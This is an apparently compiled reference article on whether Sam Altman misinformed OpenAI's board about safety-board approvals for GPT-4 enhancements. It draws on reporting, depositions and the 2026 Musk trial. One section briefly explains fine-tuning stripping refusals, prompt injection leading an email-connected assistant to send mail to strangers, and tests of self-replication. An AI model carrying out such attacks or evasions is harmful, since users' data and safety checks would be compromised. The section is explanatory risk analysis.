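# The disputed safety approvals of GPT-4 enhancements at OpenAI

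## OpenAI's board and the joint safety review with Microsoft

In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told the company's board of directors that a safety board run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing to release. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documentation and reportedly found that the safety board had approved only one. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Journalists have since connected that decision with the disputed approvals.

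Most readers learned of the story from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from that book, repeats Hagey's description of the enhancements as "somewhat controversial". In this reporting, an enhancement is a feature of GPT-4 or a way of deploying it that needed its own safety approval. "Winter of 2022" must mean around December of that year, because OpenAI first showed GPT-4 to its directors in the summer.

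The episode involved two boards. OpenAI's board consisted of the directors of the OpenAI nonprofit, who could dismiss the chief executive. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which some reports call the "joint safety board", was the joint body with Microsoft that reviewed powerful models before release.

### The directors and their duty

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit company to raise money. In 2022 the nonprofit still controlled that company. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company and held a minority stake, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, which decided who ran OpenAI. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of the directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

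Unlike directors of an ordinary company, who look after shareholders' interests, OpenAI's directors answered to a mission: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the mission comes first in this "very unusual organization" (Fortune, 2023). On that understanding, safety approvals concerned the directors in a way they might not at another software company, because the directors had to ask whether releasing a product served the mission, even if it would sell very well.

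Nine people sat on the board in December 2022. Three of them worked at OpenAI.

| Director | Position | Left the board |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | 17 November 2023 (rejoined March 2024) |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and the board's chairman | 17 November 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | November 2023, on Altman's return |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Stayed on after Altman's return |
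| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | November 2023, on Altman's return |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | November 2023, on Altman's return |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn | March 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Venture capitalist | March 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman | Summer 2023 |

The three departures earlier in 2023 reduced the board from nine directors to six, which lowered the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. The day after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) listed the remaining board as Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, the four who had voted Altman out. The same four would have been one vote short of a majority in December 2022, when Toner reportedly made her check.

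### How the DSB worked

The clearest descriptions of the DSB date from October 2023, when both companies answered a request from the British government ahead of its AI Safety Summit. Microsoft wrote that the two companies set up the DSB's processes in 2021, well before any law required them. Together they defined capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment", where downstream deployment means later use in products and services.

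For each review, staff at the two companies prepared what Microsoft called "detailed artefacts", which recorded how the companies had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate". The review also included "model capability discovery" (finding out what the model could do). If Microsoft then wanted to put the model into one of its products, it ran a second safety review of that product without OpenAI.

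Microsoft wrote of the DSB reviewing models, but OpenAI (2023) used a stronger verb in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, writing that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". By that description, both companies needed the DSB's consent to release such models. The DSB had no say over training, so OpenAI could build a model of any size without asking it.

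OpenAI also called GPT-4 the "first eligible deployment". Microsoft said in the same month that the companies had used the process on several frontier models, including GPT-4. Both statements can be true if the other models came after GPT-4. If OpenAI's statement is right, the DSB was handling its first case in the winter of 2022, and neither company had much experience with what an approval covered or how to report one. Microsoft reportedly tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India through Bing in 2022 before the DSB had approved it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists that test among the "red flags" behind Altman's dismissal.

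In their descriptions of the DSB, OpenAI and Microsoft did not name its members or say how many seats each company held. They also did not say whether decisions required a majority or unanimity, or whether one company could block the other. Both described the kind of testing that informed a review, but not the record a review produced, such as minutes or a signed decision. The approval records for the GPT-4 enhancements have not become public, so everything known about their contents comes from the accounts of people who saw them or heard about them.

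It is unclear whether the joint DSB still operates. Both companies wrote in 2023 that they expected it to change, and each has since published its own procedure. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a section on deployment decisions. These separate procedures do not prove that the DSB has closed, since Microsoft was already running its own product reviews alongside it in 2023.

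### Why one model could need several approvals

A safety board could approve GPT-4 in one form and leave it unapproved in another because much of the risk depends on what people can do with the model and what it has access to, and both change from one deployment to the next. Reporting on the episode mentions two examples, fine-tuning and use as a personal assistant.

Testers can directly probe the base model, which here means GPT-4 as OpenAI trained it, before a customer adapts it or a company builds a product on it. Before the public release, OpenAI had outside experts test whether GPT-4 could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found that it sometimes shortened the research by several hours compared with ordinary search engines, but that access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself to produce such a weapon. Other experts found that it could explain some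 software vulnerabilities but did poorly at writing code to exploit them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that OpenAI invited to test early versions, found them ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources on their own.

OpenAI responded to the cybersecurity findings partly by training GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests, but fine-tuning can undo such protection. A customer fine-tunes a model by supplying examples of the answers it should give, and further training on those examples adjusts the model's parameters. A law firm might do this so that the model drafts contracts in the firm's style. The same process can weaken the model's tendency to refuse, whether or not the customer intends it, and it produces a model that the original testers never saw. A reviewer therefore also has to ask who may fine-tune the model, what data the company will accept, and who tests the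 altered version.

An assistant raises other problems, even if the model's parameters stay the same. To be useful, it may need to read a person's messages, keep private details and act on that person's behalf. Microsoft's 2023 account describes prompt injection, an attack in which text from a user or a third party causes a model to do something unintended. Such an attack can make a model that only answers questions give a bad answer, but it could make an assistant with access to an email account send the account's contents to a stranger. Testing the base model for knowledge of weapons would reveal very little about this danger.

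Safeguards can also be specific to a product. Microsoft released Bing Chat, its GPT-4 search assistant, in stages, filtered its output, linked answers to their sources, and limited the number of exchanges in a session because long conversations tended to drift. A customer who reached GPT-4 by another route would not automatically get these safeguards, so an approval that relied on them would not cover that customer's use.

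Both companies had some experience in judging uses separately from models. According to Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a 2023 policy blueprint for India, Microsoft had completed roughly 600 reviews of sensitive uses of AI since 2019, under a programme separate from the DSB. OpenAI published one safety report for GPT-4 and another for its ability to interpret images, which it added to ChatGPT later. Neither company's description of the DSB explicitly says that every enhancement needed a separate approval, a detail that comes from the reporting on the episode. Microsoft's phrase "downstream deployment" is consistent with such a rule, but vague enough that two people could disagree about where one deployment ended and the next began.

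### How information reached the directors

The DSB was part of OpenAI and Microsoft's process for releasing models. Neither company mentioned a duty to report to the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit when describing the DSB. In December 2022, six of the nine directors had jobs elsewhere and depended on OpenAI's executives to tell them which reviews had taken place and how they had ended.

In a 2024 podcast interview that Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes, Toner described Altman as the board's "main conduit to the company" and its main source of information about it. As an example, she said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Toner was explaining Altman's dismissal, which she had voted for, so she was an interested party. Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI and sat on the board, could also have informed the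 other directors. But both held senior posts under Altman, which made it awkward for them to act as a check on what he told the board.

McCauley, who served on the board from November 2018 to November 2023, had similar concerns. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, she testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she had growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit company.

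The word "approved" mattered because the outside directors could not rerun the tests on GPT-4. They could only confirm that the people responsible for a review had finished it and agreed to the release. A director who heard that the DSB had approved three enhancements could reasonably stop asking about all three. If it had approved only one, the directors would have believed that a safeguard was in place for the other two when it was not, whether Altman had misled them or was himself mistaken. A director could check by asking for the paperwork, as Toner reportedly did, but would have little reason to ask unless something already seemed doubtful.

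Soon after Altman's return, OpenAI changed, on paper, how safety reports would reach its board. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes a December 2023 plan under which an internal advisory group would send its reports to the company's leadership and the board at the same time. Executives would still make the decision, but the directors would no longer have to rely on the chief executive's summary.

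### Timeline

- **2021:** Microsoft and OpenAI set up the DSB's processes. Toner joined OpenAI's board late in the year.
- **Summer 2022:** OpenAI showed GPT-4 to its directors.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on an earlier model.
- **Winter of 2022:** Altman reportedly told the directors that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 enhancements.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4.
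- **17 November 2023:** The board dismissed Altman.
- **22 November 2023:** Altman returned as chief executive after most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats under the agreement that brought him back.

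## What journalists reported about the GPT-4 approvals

The approvals episode became public more than two years after it reportedly happened. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal ran an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* under the headline "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI". The book came out on 20 May. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which reportedly retold the story in more detail. Apart from the directors' own statements, most of what the public knows about the episode comes from these two accounts.

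### Hagey's account

According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for documentation and then found that the DSB had approved only one of them.

The detail about documentation appears in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), an unsigned summary that should be read with some care, since it misspells McCauley's name. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports only that Toner "later learned" of the discrepancy, without specifying how long after Altman's statement.

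Summaries of the excerpt agree on the numbers but differ in how strongly they describe Altman's statement. In *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he "told" the board about the approvals, while in TBPN Digest he "claimed" them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "explicitly" claimed them. None of the three quotes Altman. The stronger wording comes from people retelling Hagey's story, so it is not evidence of how clearly Altman spoke.

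It is also unclear whether the directors, OpenAI's staff or Hagey considered the enhancements controversial. If the directors already had doubts about the enhancements, that would help explain why Toner wanted to see paperwork instead of accepting the chief executive's word.

Another possible reason is that she had few other ways to check. According to TBPN Digest, Toner and McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical knowledge to judge how risky the GPT models were. They wanted an AI safety expert on the board, but Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates, and the directors argued for a year without agreeing on one. The digest does not date this dispute, so it may have come after the approvals episode.

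Some journalists who covered the excerpt left out the disputed approvals. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* focused on Microsoft's role, including the India test. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, traced the crisis to the summer of 2023, when a director learned by chance of problems with OpenAI's Startup Fund, which turned out to belong to Altman personally. Both articles also reported the allegation that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no DSB review.

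These omissions are weak evidence of anything, because a short article can only use a few incidents from a long excerpt. The articles that do mention the three enhancements also add little support for the claim, because they all repeat Hagey's account.

Al-Sibai describes Hagey's excerpt as based on dozens of interviews with insiders, and TBPN Digest specifies that Hagey interviewed participants in Altman's firing and reinstatement. Those interviews covered the whole story of the firing, but far fewer people would have known first-hand what Altman told the directors about three enhancements, and fewer still would have seen what Toner received when she asked for documentation. The summaries do not identify who told Hagey about either.

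Mowshowitz, who had concluded long before the excerpt appeared that Altman deserved to be fired, argued that either the directors had a duty to dismiss him or they were "outright lying about what happened". For the approvals episode, at least, another possibility is that the directors described the paperwork truthfully and Altman had made an honest mistake about it.

### The New Yorker investigation

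Farrow and Marantz's article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", reportedly places Altman's assurance at a board meeting in December 2022. It also reportedly identifies two features of GPT-4 that lacked the DSB's approval: fine-tuning and deployment as a personal assistant.

If the New Yorker's description is right, the missing approvals concerned substantial decisions about how people would use GPT-4, with risks that tests of the base model could miss. Without that description, "three enhancements" could mean anything from a cosmetic change to a new way of giving the model access to someone's email.

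A December meeting would also have come within about a month of ChatGPT's launch, which Toner has said the board learned about on Twitter. Learning of the launch that way might have made an outside director more likely to check what executives told her, but this is only a guess based on the dates.

Farrow and Marantz's investigation covers far more than GPT-4. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss the resulting 16,000-word article, which ranges from possible fraud to Altman's dealings in the Gulf. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz said they had spent over a year on the article, interviewed Altman repeatedly, and spoken to more than a hundred people with close connections to him, including some who defended him.

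The reporters obtained the memos Sutskever had compiled about Altman's conduct before the firing. Marantz said the memos contained no "smoking gun" and that their force came from the pattern of behaviour they described. The reporters did not print everything they heard. Farrow said they spent months looking into damaging rumours about Altman's personal life, some of which rivals were promoting, and found no evidence for the most persistent one.

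Neither reporter discussed the three enhancements in the radio interview. Farrow came closest when he said people alleged that Altman had deceived some directors and executives about "the safety testing requirements of some product". The mention of directors fits the approvals episode, but "requirements" better fits the GPT-4 Turbo episode, which was a dispute about whether a model needed a review. Farrow may have been summarizing both, so the remark shows only that the article included allegations of this general kind.

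Farrow also said of Altman, "I think he often believes what he is saying in the moment". Farrow was speaking about Altman's character in general, so the remark does not establish what Altman believed about the three enhancements.

### How the two accounts compare

| | Hagey (March and May 2025) | Farrow and Marantz (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Winter of 2022 | A board meeting in December 2022 |
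| Number | Three enhancements, one of them approved | Two features reportedly without approval |
| Features named | None in summaries of the excerpt | Fine-tuning and a personal assistant |
| Research for the whole work | Dozens of interviews with insiders | More than a hundred people, Altman himself and Sutskever's memos |

The dates are compatible, though the New Yorker is more precise. The numbers also match. If the DSB had approved one of three enhancements, two were left, and the New Yorker reportedly names two. This suggests that fine-tuning and the personal assistant were the two unapproved enhancements in Hagey's account, though the writers may have divided up the features differently.

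It is harder to say whether the second account independently confirms the first. Two teams of experienced reporters worked on the story about a year apart, and the later team had the chance to question Altman. Farrow and Marantz also named the features, which suggests that they did some reporting of their own. But anyone who could tell Hagey about three enhancements probably knew what they were, and could have given Farrow and Marantz the names too.

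Only nine directors, including Altman, could have heard his statement, and one of them, McCauley, has since confirmed it herself. Toner is the obvious witness to the check itself. She had publicly criticised Altman's honesty since at least May 2024, when Fortune (2024) covered her allegations, so both sets of reporters would have known to approach her. They may also have spoken to other directors who had heard about the discrepancy from her, in which case several people could sincerely repeat the same story even if only one of them had seen the documents.

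Murati is another possible source. Mowshowitz, who said he had no inside information, inferred that she had been a key source for the directors' complaints and "presumably" for the Wall Street Journal article too. As chief technology officer, she may well have known what the DSB had approved, but she was not a director, so she was not an obvious witness to what Altman told the board.

The two accounts also draw on some of the same written material. According to TBPN Digest, Sutskever sent Toner PDF files documenting what he regarded as Altman's lies, and Mowshowitz's summary adds that screenshots from Murati's Slack messages supported many of the examples. Hagey described this material, and Farrow and Marantz later worked from Sutskever's memos. It is unclear whether the memos mention the approvals episode. The summaries connect the screenshots with a different safety example, the GPT-4 Turbo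 episode, and a written message from Altman about that episode reportedly exists. No comparable message about the three enhancements has surfaced.

The New Yorker account therefore makes it less likely that Hagey misunderstood or misreported what she heard. It is much weaker evidence that Toner's finding was correct, because both accounts may depend on Toner's reading of the same documents. Confirmation from a member of the DSB, or from someone at Microsoft who handled the approvals, would be much stronger evidence, and the approval records themselves would be stronger still.

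### What the accounts leave open

Hagey's book has more room for the episode than the newspaper excerpt did, and may answer some of the questions below that coverage of the two accounts does not.

The first uncertainty is Altman's exact wording. If he said "The safety board has approved all three," a document could disprove it. But "We've been through all three with the safety board" could be true even if the DSB had not made a decision, and a listener might easily remember it as a claim of approval. Minutes of the December meeting might settle the matter if they recorded his words closely enough, but OpenAI has not published any.

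It is also unclear what Toner received when she asked for documentation. She might have seen signed decisions, minutes, an email thread or a summary written by an employee. A record that the DSB had considered three enhancements and approved only one would be strong evidence against Altman's reported statement. If Toner received paperwork for one enhancement and nothing for the others, the evidence would be weaker, since the DSB could have approved the others without anyone filing the paperwork properly. A journalist could write that only one enhancement "had been approved" in either case.

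Neither account, as others have reported it, identifies the enhancement that had been approved, which makes it hard to judge how large the error was. If the DSB had approved a minor feature but not yet fine-tuning or the personal assistant, Altman's statement would have been wrong about the most important decisions. If it had approved the riskiest of the three, the directors would have been less badly misinformed, although still misinformed about the other two.

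It is unclear what happened to the other two enhancements. The DSB may have later approved or rejected them, or OpenAI may have dropped them or released them without approval. GPT-4 reached the public through Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023 and through ChatGPT in March, but those launches don't settle the question, because OpenAI could have added the enhancements afterwards. Bing Chat was a kind of assistant, but journalists did not identify it as the "personal assistant" that lacked approval.

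The episode would be more serious if OpenAI had released the enhancements without the required reviews. Telling directors that a review is complete when it is not misinforms them, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the product. Releasing the product without the review would also bypass the DSB and could expose users to risks that nobody had properly assessed. The reported facts about the three enhancements support only the charge that directors were misinformed. The India test reportedly did involve deployment without approval, and readers can easily confuse the two incidents when they appear together.

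Journalists covering the accounts also did not report what Toner did with her finding. She may have confronted Altman, told the other outside directors or kept it to herself until later events made it seem more important. If she raised it with Altman, his answer could show whether he had an explanation at the time.

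## What directors and executives have said themselves

In May 2024, ten months before Hagey's story appeared, Helen Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" at OpenAI, as Fortune reported. She did not name any GPT-4 enhancement or mention the DSB in that statement.

The approvals episode still fits Toner's words better than the other known incidents involving the DSB, because it is the only one in which Altman allegedly gave the directors wrong information about a safety review. In the India test he allegedly kept quiet, and in the GPT-4 Turbo episode he allegedly misinformed Mira Murati, who was not a director. But Toner did not list the "multiple occasions" she mentioned, so she may have had other conversations in mind as well. She spoke long before the excerpt came out,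 so she cannot have shaped her complaint to match it. However, she was not under oath, and no lawyer for Altman was there to question her.

### McCauley's answer under oath

Tasha McCauley came closer to confirming the story directly, in sworn pretrial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. Lawyers deposed many of the people involved in Altman's dismissal. Heath (2026) reports in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence that January, including parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman, Murati, Toner and McCauley. The Verge's long excerpt from Heath's article, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes the relevant exchange.

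A lawyer put six incidents to McCauley and asked whether each was among those that led the board to fire Altman:

- **An AI safety expert for the board.** The lawyer described Altman as dragging his feet over adding one. McCauley said the failure to add independent members and a safety expert "exacerbated our concerns, yes".
- **The three enhancements.** Asked about Altman's "representation" that the safety board had approved all three, she answered, "Yes, that was a factor."
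- **The India test.** She agreed that the incidents included Altman's failure to disclose that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without review by the joint safety board.
- **ChatGPT.** She agreed that they included his failure to inform the board before the release.
- **Toner's seat.** She agreed that they included Altman misrepresenting her, McCauley, as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
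- **GPT-4 Turbo.** Asked about Altman's alleged misrepresentation that the legal department had told him the model needed no safety board review, she said yes and added that "we saw screenshots to that effect".

Three of the six concern the DSB: the enhancements, the India test and GPT-4 Turbo.

McCauley's answer about the enhancements is the only sworn statement about the approvals that journalists have quoted from a director who voted to dismiss Altman. She was on the board in December 2022, so she could have heard Altman make the statement herself. She answered under penalty of perjury, unlike anonymous sources who speak to reporters.

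McCauley's answer is only five words long, though, and the lawyer supplied everything else. The lawyer assumed that Altman had made the representation and asked only whether it had contributed to the firing. In the published exchange, the lawyer did not ask how many enhancements the DSB had approved, how the directors found out, or what Altman told them. McCauley plainly thought the representation was false, since a true statement would have been no reason to dismiss anyone. But she did not say that the DSB had approved only one enhancement, and that number still comes from the journalists' accounts.

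The lawyer's wording also closely matches the published story. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* uses the same unusual word, "enhancements", and the same number, and at least three of the other five incidents on the lawyer's list appear in coverage of Hagey's excerpt. The lawyer may have worked from the Wall Street Journal, or may have had an internal document, such as a list the directors drew up in 2023, that one of Hagey's sources had also relied on. A document from that time would be much better evidence than a newspaper article read back to a witness, but the exchange does not show which one the lawyer used.

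McCauley qualified her answer about the safety expert, and on GPT-4 Turbo she volunteered that the directors had seen screenshots, so she was not agreeing to everything automatically. She offered no such detail about the enhancements, perhaps because she had no document in mind, or only because witnesses tend to answer yes-or-no questions briefly. She was not the person who reportedly asked for the paperwork, so what she knew about its contents probably came from Toner.

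She too had an interest in the matter, because she had voted for the dismissal and lost her seat over it. Jurors watched parts of her deposition on video on 7 May 2026. According to Bay City News (2026), she spoke of "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". News reports from that day quote her on GPT-4 Turbo but not on the three enhancements, so it is unclear whether the jurors heard that answer.

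### What Toner and Zilis added

Toner could settle much of this by describing what she asked for and what she received. The published excerpts from her deposition don't include this, though they cover other disputes, often in detail. Heath quotes her describing an April 2023 email in which Altman told the directors that Adam D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large for him to stay on the board. She explained why D'Angelo's company did not meet the directors' previously agreed test for a conflict, recalled urging Altman by phone to talk to D'Angelo first, and said she later learned that Altman had never properly raised the problem with him.

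An equally full account of the GPT-4 paperwork would be valuable. It may exist in parts of the deposition that the court did not unseal or that journalists did not quote.

Jurors watched about an hour of Toner's deposition. According to the Verge's live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she said that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no clear-cut way to test their safety. She also said the methods of OpenAI's safety board, presumably the DSB, had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

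That remark is relevant to the disputed approvals. If the DSB's methods were still slapdash in the winter of 2022, staff could have disagreed about whether it had approved an enhancement, and Altman could have repeated a mistaken report in good faith.

Shivon Zilis, who was also a director in December 2022, testified in person that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the directors. She said this was the first concern she raised internally about Altman. Toner said the lack of notice had not surprised her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". If Zilis is right about the other directors, Altman gave his assurance about GPT-4 to a board that was already unhappy about being left out.

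Zilis is an imperfect witness. She has children with Musk, and his lawyers both called her and represented her. Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. The live blog records nothing from her about the three enhancements. She left the board in March 2023, so she may never have heard what Toner found.

### The India test

In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited Microsoft's 2022 trial of GPT-4 in India, reportedly run without the DSB's approval, as evidence that OpenAI's leaders had put profit ahead of safety. They wrote that Microsoft at first denied the trial had happened, then changed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

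The India test is better established than the approvals episode because Microsoft, which ran the test, reversed its position and acknowledged it. Altman's part in it remains uncertain. The lawyer who questioned McCauley referred to Altman's "failure to disclose" the test, which assumes that he knew about it in time to tell the directors. McCauley agreed, but did not say when Altman learned of the test or how the directors did.

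Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified on the same day that jurors watched McCauley's deposition. The press mostly quoted her on the company's general direction. She said OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products and eventually closed both of its long-term safety teams, including her own. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* adds that she had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted even less on safety. She also said that Musk's AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She is more credible because she said things that hurt Musk's side, but she was not a director and had no obvious way of knowing what Altman told the board about GPT-4.

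### The GPT-4 Turbo episode

Murati gave the most detailed testimony about any of the three incidents involving the DSB. Jurors watched her recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. According to Peters (2026) in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she said "No."

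Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel and later became its chief strategy officer. She testified that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and called the difference a "misalignment". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB. Peters does not name the model. In her deposition, McCauley made the same allegation about the legal department and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

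Murati's account is stronger evidence than McCauley's answer about the enhancements, because Murati described a conversation she had taken part in and a check she had made herself, and she named the person she had asked, who could contradict her. She was also less invested in defending the dismissal than McCauley or Toner. She supported Altman's return and criticised the board for firing him through a process that people could not trust. According to the Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she said her problem with Altman was about "Sam creating chaos", not about safety.

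Even so, Murati's testimony leaves open the possibility that Altman made an honest mistake. The published reports do not say what Kwon told her. If Kwon had given Altman an ambiguous answer about when a model needed review, Altman could have believed the wrong conclusion he passed on. Murati herself viewed his conduct in general less charitably. Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that she called him deceptive at times and complained of him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

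In both the GPT-4 Turbo episode and the approvals episode, Altman allegedly reported that somebody else had made a decision, and a colleague who checked found otherwise. In the dispute over Toner's seat, he also allegedly attributed an opinion to McCauley that she had not expressed. Toner testified that the directors worried Altman was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get his way, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. If Murati is right about GPT-4 Turbo, it is easier to believe that Altman also misreported the DSB's decisions in the winter of 2022, but her testimony does not help establish what the DSB had approved that winter.

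### Keeping the incidents apart

Some coverage of the trial merged these two incidents. Business Insider reported McCauley as saying that Altman had wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review "before its launch in India". That combines the legal department's supposed advice from 2023 with Microsoft's 2022 test in India, which used a version of the original GPT-4. In the deposition, McCauley answered the lawyer's separate questions about each incident.

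| | Approvals episode | India test | GPT-4 Turbo episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Winter of 2022 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Allegation against Altman | He said the DSB had approved three enhancements when it had approved one | He did not disclose a test that went ahead without DSB review | He said the legal department had decided that the model needed no DSB review |
| Person or people allegedly misinformed | The directors | The directors | Murati |
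| Release or test without DSB review | Unknown | Yes, reportedly | No, according to Murati |
| Sworn testimony quoted here | McCauley | McCauley | Murati and McCauley |

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on how nonprofits should be run. Molo asked him to assume, among other things, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, Bay City News reported. But Murati had testified the day before that she made sure the model was reviewed. Schizer was giving an opinion on Molo's version of events, so his answer is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review.

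Schizer testified more broadly that a nonprofit's directors oversee its officers rather than manage the organisation themselves, and that it is unacceptable for a chief executive to fail to give them complete and reliable information. By that standard, a wrong statement about the DSB's approvals would be a serious matter for the board.

### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and Altman because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations ran out. OpenAI's lawyers had pressed this point in their closing argument, while Musk's side attacked Altman's credibility. GDN Online described the claims before the jury as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity and profited from it.

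The jurors based their verdict on the deadline, so they did not decide whether Altman misled the directors about GPT-4, and they could have reached the same verdict whether or not they believed McCauley and Murati. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had also kept the case narrow, telling the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk said he planned to appeal.

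## OpenAI's response and how much the episode counted

Altman has denied under oath that he is dishonest, but neither the published extracts from his deposition nor news reports of his trial testimony include a specific answer from him about the three enhancements. He may have given one in a part of the deposition that the court kept sealed or that journalists did not quote. It is unclear whether OpenAI commented on the claim when Hagey's excerpt appeared. Altman might reject Toner's account, accept it with an explanation, or not remember the conversation.

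### General denials and specific ones

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman answered "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes, Quartz (2026) reported. He disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026). When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he said "I do not think so", DW reported. Altman's lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew.

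None of this settles what happened in any single incident, since a generally honest person can still make a false statement. Altman was much more specific about OpenAI's Startup Fund, which he had owned without telling the directors. He testified, Robertson and colleagues reported, that he held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and that giving it to anyone else would have had bad tax consequences. Someone with access to the fund's records could test this. As far as is known, he has offered no comparable explanation for what he told the directors about GPT-4.

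OpenAI's lawyers also challenged the GPT-4 Turbo allegation at Ilya Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025. One of them asked whether he knew if the model had gone through the DSB, and whether Altman had supported or opposed that. Sutskever did not know. The questions indicate which part of the allegation OpenAI considered weak, though they are not a denial. The published extracts from the deposition contain no similar questions about the three enhancements.

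Altman testified that when the directors dismissed him, they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain why. If so, nobody asked him about the three enhancements at the time, and his failure to answer then is not evidence of anything. By May 2026 he had had the chance to answer, because the Wall Street Journal and the New Yorker had both published the story. But a defendant in a lawsuit has good reasons to say no more than he must, and the trial did not press him much on the details. When Molo raised the New Yorker article, OpenAI's lawyers objected and the judge told Molo to move on.

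Altman came closest to an explanation in a remark about the old board in general. "I feel badly for the misunderstandings," he said, according to Robertson and colleagues. He also called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

### The WilmerHale review

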